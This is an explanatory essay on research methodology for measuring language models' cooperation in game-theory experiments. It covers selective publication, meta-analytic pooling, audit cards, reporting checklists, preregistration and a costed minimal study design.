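Suppose a model's cooperation rate is normally distributed across reasonable prompts, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If a researcher tries five prompts and publishes only the most cooperative result, the published rate will on average be about 23 points above the model's mean (the highest of five draws averages 1.16 standard deviations above it). Another researcher, looking for ruthlessness, who publishes only the least cooperative of five results will on average report a rate about 23 points below the mean. The two published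 rates would differ by about 46 points on average for the same model, even if neither paper contains an error.

If very high and very low cooperation rates are equally publishable, the average across many papers could still be roughly right, but the spread between papers would be exaggerated. If readers find only high rates interesting, the average will be too high, and adding more papers won't correct it.

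Medical researchers look for selective publication by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, since a small study often needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. This check is less useful for experiments on language models, because a researcher who has found a striking prompt can easily run it another thousand times. A selected result can therefore have a very narrow confidence interval.

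Selection can also happen within a paper, when a summary leaves out exceptions. Akata and colleagues conclude that no particular feature of the prompt caused GPT-4's unforgiving play. Yet their figure caption lists two exceptions, both with payoffs in coins, where the rate of joint cooperation was above 10%. The general pattern may well be right, but another researcher who used coins would need to know about these exceptions before comparing results.

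### When does it make sense to pool rates?

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. The simplest way to combine cooperation rates is to divide the total number of cooperative choices by the total number of choices, but this would give most weight to the studies with the longest games. Liu and colleagues' three runs of a two-player game contain 3,000 choices per condition, sixty times as many as the 50 first-round answers Pal and colleagues collected from each model. Because those choices come from only three independent runs, they may contain less information than the 50 answers.

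Even with proper weighting, pooling cooperation rates is easiest to defend when the studies used the same model version, payoffs, horizon, type of opponent and instructed goal, and counted the same decisions. Multiplying every payoff by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them should in theory make no difference, but even this needs checking, because Llama 3 8B's cooperation rose from 51% to 100% when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos rescaled the payoffs in this way.

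If the studies differ, it is usually better to pool differences measured within each study. For example, several teams could each run some games with a known last round and some with an unknown one, keeping everything else the same, and a meta-analyst could average the differences in cooperation. Each team's prompt and model would affect both of its conditions, so much of their influence would cancel out.

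Even a difference between conditions can mislead if it is measured in overall cooperation rates, because its size can depend on the length of the game. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round games with a known end, GPT-5 defected only in the last round, which lowered its overall cooperation rate from 100% to 90%. In a 100-round game, the same behaviour would lower it only to 99%. A meta-analyst who pooled overall rates would therefore find that announcing the end had a larger effect in the shorter game, even though its effect on last-round cooperation was the same in both.

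When researchers have released the moves from every game, as Akata and colleagues have, a meta-analyst can calculate the same measure for each study. They could then compare first-round cooperation, or cooperation after the opponent's first defection, across games of different lengths. Recalculating can't remove the influence of the prompt or show how a model would have played against an opponent it never faced.

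Pooling is also defensible when the aim is to describe how much cooperation rates vary. A model's rates in ten different experiments could show whether it cooperates in nearly all of them or only under certain conditions. For that purpose, the range of rates and the conditions behind each one are more useful than the average.

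## What should a study do and report to be believed?

Before researchers use a cooperation rate to support a claim about a model, they have to test how much the rate depends on their own design choices and report enough for others to check the result. Several groups have recently proposed standards for testing, reporting or both.

### The Social Simulation Audit Card

Ye and colleagues designed the Social Simulation Audit Card for simulations in which language models stand in for people, but its five steps suit most game experiments. The card is part of TRAILS, their list of 13 features of a simulation that a researcher could vary. Eight are design-level, such as the model and group size, and five are representation-level, such as prompt layout.

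1. State the claim and what has to remain true for it to survive.
2. Choose which features to vary, and say for each whether it is part of the situation that the claim describes.
3. Before seeing any results, fix the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the criterion for survival.
4. Report how far each change moved the result, with the uncertainty.
5. Classify the claim as robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive, and limit it to the conditions tested.

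The second step determines how to interpret a change in the result. Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 social-media users and measured the share of their interactions that were with people on their own side of a debate. The share was about 54% in two networks but 46% in a third, where fewer users started out connected to like-minded people. Who is connected to whom is part of the social situation, so the claim that users mostly interact with their own side is scope-limited, meaning it holds only in some networks. The layout of a persona is not part of the social situation, but it had a large effect on GPT-5.2, so Ye and colleagues call the claim of stable cooperation implementation-sensitive.

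The card lets the researcher set an easy or a hard criterion for survival. GPT-5.2 cooperated about 98%, 23% and 97% of the time with the three layouts, so the claim that it cooperates in at least a fifth of rounds survives all three, but the claim that it cooperates in most rounds fails with the second. A researcher could also describe a troublesome feature as part of the situation after seeing the results, which would turn an implementation-sensitive claim into a scope-limited one. The third step prevents both problems if the researcher really does it first. Ye and colleagues say their own case studies were neither preregistered nor exhaustive.

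They also want the amount of checking to match the claim. A study that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest checks, one that explains why cooperation emerges needs more, and one that informs policy needs the most. They advise researchers to start with the features most likely to produce the result on their own, to try several alternatives for each, and to test models from several developers before writing about "LLM agents" in general.

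### SILICA's three grades

Bin Tareaf set numerical conditions for the grades in SILICA, his software for testing open-weight models.

| Grade | What a finding needs |
| --- | --- |
| Exploratory | It appears under the standard prompt in at least one model |
| Robust | It also keeps its direction in at least 80% of the conditions, in at least three model families, and altered payoffs don't reverse it |
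| Transferable | It also matches the human result in an equivalence test, and the transcripts fit the mechanism found in people |

After 9,115 runs of twelve models, his only robust finding was that populations playing the naming game settle on a shared name. His other findings were exploratory, and none was transferable.

Fixed conditions show how close a finding came to failing. The naming-game result held in seven models from exactly three families, Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. The two Qwen families come from the same developer, so a rule that required three developers would have left the finding exploratory. Bin Tareaf discloses that the grades weren't in the analysis plan he deposited before his first recorded run, so readers can't rule out that he chose the conditions after seeing some results. That matters more for a finding that only just met them.

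In the altered naming game, players earned points for choosing different names. A population would satisfy the condition about altered payoffs if it ignored these incentives and kept agreeing on a name, but would fail it if it followed the new payoffs. The condition is therefore a reasonable test of the claim that models have a habit of converging, but not of the claim that they coordinate to earn points.

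SILICA's robust grade isn't designed for cooperation rates either. For the prisoner's dilemma, it depends on whether cooperation declines over the rounds, as it does among people. A model that cooperated 95% of the time under every prompt would fail because it would show no decline.

Bin Tareaf also differs from Ye and colleagues on what counts as an "exploratory" study. He uses the term for his lowest grade, which requires only a single prompt and a single model. Ye and colleagues expect even an exploratory study to show that its result doesn't depend on one prompt, one random seed or one model. Their standard is more useful to a reader, because almost any published result would meet his.

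### What the reporting checklists require

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checklist called GUIDE-LLM. The researchers started with 29 candidate items, had 68 experts rate them, and then had 80 experts vote on a revised list. Fourteen items won more than two thirds of the votes. Most of the experts also co-wrote the paper, so the vote shows what this group agreed on rather than what the whole field would accept.

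Lin's *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* also lists minimum details to report. The table compares this list with the current *GUIDE-LLM* template.

| Detail | GUIDE-LLM | Lin's workflow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | Exact version and date of access | Provider, version and date of use |
| Prompts | Exact text, and how it changed during the study | Exact text, and results with other prompts |
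| Settings | Temperature, token limit, reasoning effort, number of runs | Temperature and other main settings |
| Exclusions | How the researchers handled unusable replies, and whether they excluded data | Departures from the planned procedure |
| Transcripts | Whether the authors share logs or transcripts, with a fuller item that is optional | Raw outputs |
| Preregistration | No item | Required, with a rule for when to stop collecting data |

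The largest differences concern transcripts and preregistration. Authors can complete the GUIDE-LLM form while stating that they share no transcripts. Contamination and comparison with other models are optional items. The vote on contamination is a little surprising, since Barrie, who was involved in the naming-game dispute, is one of the main authors.

*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), written for political and social scientists, recommends a supplement summarising the other models, prompts and settings the researchers explored. Readers need this to judge whether a striking result was selected from many. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for research on public administration, requires an account of how the researchers parsed and cleaned the output. Without it, readers can't see how often a model failed to follow the instructions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies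 in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) separates requirements from recommendations, so readers can tell which omissions are serious.

A reporting checklist might not have caught the false defections attributed to Kimi K2. The researchers could have correctly reported their token limit under GUIDE-LLM without noticing the empty replies. The item on unusable replies might have led them to check how the software handled empty ones, but it only requires a description. Requiring them to report the share of moves that the software filled in would have exposed the problem at once.

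### Preregistration when a pilot takes minutes

To preregister a study, researchers publish their hypothesis, measures and planned analysis before collecting data. This prevents them from choosing whichever measure looks best after seeing the results. For example, if they name first-round cooperation as the main outcome, they can't later switch to the overall cooperation rate.

Preregistration also gives some assurance in studies of human subjects that the researchers haven't already seen the results, because recruiting people is slow and expensive and usually leaves a record. But researchers can run a whole experiment on language models in an afternoon, discard the results, write a plan that predicts them, and run the experiment again. The plan would have a genuine timestamp, which wouldn't reveal the first run.

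Bin Tareaf's study shows what a timestamp can establish. He deposited his plan, the human results for comparison and the analysis code on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, at 07:02 UTC on 15 August 2026. The first run in his released record began at 10:05. He didn't convert the deposit into a frozen registration, which would have locked the plan, so he calls it a timestamped public deposit. He says he hasn't changed the deposit since.

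The three-hour gap between the plan's deposit and the first run matters less than it seems. Depositing the plan three weeks ahead wouldn't have been better evidence that he hadn't already tried the games, because he could have done so before depositing it. None of his 9,115 recorded runs failed to execute, so he had probably tested the software before they began, which is good practice. The plan does show that he fixed his main outcomes and equivalence margins before the recorded runs.

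Researchers can make undisclosed pilots less useful. They can test their software on a model outside the comparison. They can also publish 200 candidate prompts and then select 20 using a random number generated later, such as a lottery result. A researcher could still try all 200 beforehand, but couldn't choose the 20 that gave the best result. The strongest protection is to register a prediction about a model that its developer hasn't released yet, since nobody outside the company can have piloted it.

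Preregistration shouldn't stop researchers from adding tests. Bin Tareaf added his test with shuffled names late, and it overturned his first explanation. An added test is weaker evidence than a planned one because the researcher designed it after seeing results, but researchers can label it as an addition in the paper.

### A minimal test of whether model X cooperates more than model Y

The claim "model X cooperates more than model Y" leaves out the game, the opponent and the prompts. A testable version is "This snapshot of X cooperates in more rounds than this snapshot of Y in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, played against the same program and across prompts of the kind listed." The following design is about the smallest that could support it.

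| Part | Minimum |
| --- | --- |
| Models | One dated snapshot of each, run in the same week with the same settings |
| Opponent | A program that plays tit for tat, except that it always defects in round four |
| Horizon | Ten rounds, announced to the players |
| Prompts | 20, drawn at random from a published list, with neutral names for the actions |
| Runs | 6 for each prompt and model, half with each order of the actions |
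| Payoff check | 2 further runs for each prompt and model, with altered payoffs |
| Validity record | The raw reply, the recorded move and where it came from, for every round |
| Main outcome | The difference between the models' cooperation rates, averaged over prompts |

A fixed program gives both models the same opponent, and its defection in round four shows how each model responds to being exploited.

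To test whether X values mutual benefit, the payoff check should make cooperation a bad choice, because a model that cooperates out of habit would pass a check that made mutual cooperation best for everyone. The researcher can do this by swapping two payoffs, so that mutual cooperation pays 1 point each and mutual defection pays 3. Defecting then earns a player more whatever the other does, and it also raises the two players' combined score. If X keeps choosing the formerly cooperative action, it is probably not using the payoffs in the prompt. Its higher cooperation rate in the ordinary game would still be a valid finding about its behaviour, but it would be poor evidence that X values mutual benefit.

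The researcher should write down in advance what would count as success. One reasonable rule requires the 95% confidence interval for the average difference to lie above zero, and X to cooperate more than Y with at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Suppose the true difference varies by 25 percentage points from prompt to prompt, and each model's cooperation rate varies by 20 points between runs. The interval would then extend about 13 points either way, and the experiment would detect an average difference of 18 points about 80% of the time. If the difference varied by 40 points between prompts, the interval would extend almost 20 points either way.

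The requirement of 16 prompts is stricter. If the true average difference were 18 points, X would cooperate more under only about 15 of the 20 prompts. A study might therefore show that X cooperates more on average without showing that it does so under nearly every prompt, and the paper should then claim only the average difference.

A study also needs a rule for missing moves. The software can stop a game when a model gives no usable reply after one reminder, and mark the remaining rounds as missing. The researcher then calculates the result twice, once without the missing rounds and once with every missing choice counted against the claim. If the claim is that model X cooperates more than model Y, each missing choice counts as a defection by X or cooperation by Y. Suppose X cooperates in 70% of its usable choices and Y in 50%, and 5% of each model's choices are missing. The second calculation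 gives 66.5% and 52.5%, which reduces the difference from 20 points to 14, so the missing moves can't account for all of it.

The results lead to one of the four verdicts on the audit card.

| Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| X meets both conditions, and missing moves can't reverse the result | Robust for these snapshots, this opponent and this kind of prompt |
| X meets them only in situations that the plan treated as part of the claim, such as a business setting | Scope-limited |
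| The difference reverses with the layout or the order of the actions | Implementation-sensitive |
| The interval is wide and includes zero | Inconclusive |

The design uses one opponent, one horizon and one set of ordinary payoffs, so even a robust result wouldn't show that X is more cooperative in general. A paper would need several of each to claim that, and it would also need several models from each developer to compare two developers.

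### What it would cost

The design has 240 ordinary games and 80 for the payoff check. Pechon-Elkins and Chun paid about $80 in API fees for 1,855 games and some additional tests, or a little over 4 cents per game. At that price, the design's 320 games would cost about $14.

Their price is only a rough guide. This design is cheaper in one respect, because the opponent is a program that costs nothing, whereas each of their games had two models playing. But many of their replies hit the token limit before the model had finished, and letting a reasoning model finish costs more. If each of the 3,200 choices took 5,000 tokens at an assumed $10 per million, the fees would be $160. At the 15 cents per game that Affonso paid for Claude Opus 4.6, they would be about $48.

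The researchers' time would probably cost more than the API. Someone has to write the prompts, and someone who hasn't seen the results has to check that the prompts describe the same game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's games took about two minutes each, so 320 games would take about ten hours if run one after another, and less if the software ran several at once.

### Objections to audits

One objection is that every empirical method is sensitive to the researcher's choices. Ye and colleagues reply that other fields have routines for handling this. The low cost of testing language models strengthens their reply. Repeating an economics experiment with 20 versions of the instructions would require hundreds more participants, but doing so with a language model costs only a few more dollars, so researchers have less excuse for not checking whether a result depends on the prompt.

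Auditing a two-player game is affordable if researchers change one feature at a time. With three options for each of the 13 features, testing every combination would take almost 1.6 million conditions, but changing one feature at a time takes 27, including the original. At 30 runs per condition, that is 810 games per model, or about $35 at Pechon-Elkins and Chun's price and $120 at Affonso's. However, this method can miss combinations that matter. Larger simulations also cost more to audit. One run of Ye and colleagues' social-media simulation involves about 450 decisions, compared with 20 in their prisoner's dilemma. Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers who can't test everything list what they left untested, so that others can test it.

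The most serious objection is that such experiments should only generate hypotheses, because language models aren't people, however robust the results are. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) give a good reason for this caution in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, where they distinguish a simulation's ability to reproduce a pattern from evidence that it does so in the same way as the real process. They quote the philosopher Carl Craver, who points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, though hardly anyone multiplies that way. Similarly, a population of models could reproduce human cooperation rates through a process that is little like human cooperation, and would then be a poor guide to what people would do under a new rule.

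Ye and colleagues reply that other researchers already use such simulations to evaluate policies. This shows why standards are needed, but doesn't justify the practice. They also argue that a result which survives many changes deserves more weight than one which doesn't, even if it remains weaker than evidence from people. Bin Tareaf's results support the objection, at least for small open models. Among people, letting players pay to punish each other raises contributions to a public goods game. When he gave models this option, final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine he could compare. A researcher using those four to predict the effect of punishment on people would have gotten the direction wrong.

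The objection is much weaker when the claim is about the models themselves. "X cooperates more than Y" describes two products that people use, and an experiment on them is direct evidence. Even a study that only generates hypotheses benefits from a few extra prompts, because a hypothesis based on an effect of formatting the prompt as a bullet list could waste the time of researchers who test it on people.

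### Completing a checklist without improving the study

Lin points out that reporting checklists standardise what authors disclose but don't settle what evidence a claim needs. A study could run one prompt 30 times per model, report the exact model snapshots, the full text of the prompt, the temperature and the rule for unreadable replies, and share all its code. It would then satisfy every GUIDE-LLM item that concerns the experiment, but a conclusion that one model is generally more cooperative than another would still rest on a single prompt.

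Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that authors can treat any checklist as a box-ticking exercise. They defend theirs by arguing that papers often omit even the model version and the prompt, which is a fair argument for a short list of reminders. *How to use GUIDE-LLM* recommends completing the checklist during the study, when a researcher who has to describe how empty replies were handled can still inspect them.

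A compulsory checklist doesn't guarantee careful answers, as the unfinished one in Singh and colleagues' paper shows. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, rejects papers without its checklist before review, but answering "No" is generally not a reason for rejection, according to the instructions reproduced in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026). This policy doesn't penalise authors for admitting that they left something out, so reviewers have to read the answers and decide whether each omission undermines the claim.

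Questions that need a number are harder to answer mechanically than yes-or-no questions. For a game experiment, the most useful numbers would be the lowest and highest cooperation rates across prompts, the share of moves that the software supplied, the cooperation rate under the altered payoffs, and how many prompts the researchers tried but didn't report. A reviewer can compare each of these directly with the claim. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate ranged from 23% to 98% across prompts. A paper could summarize that result as "We checked for prompt sensitivity", but reporting the range would make it very difficult to call the model cooperative without saying which prompt it had.
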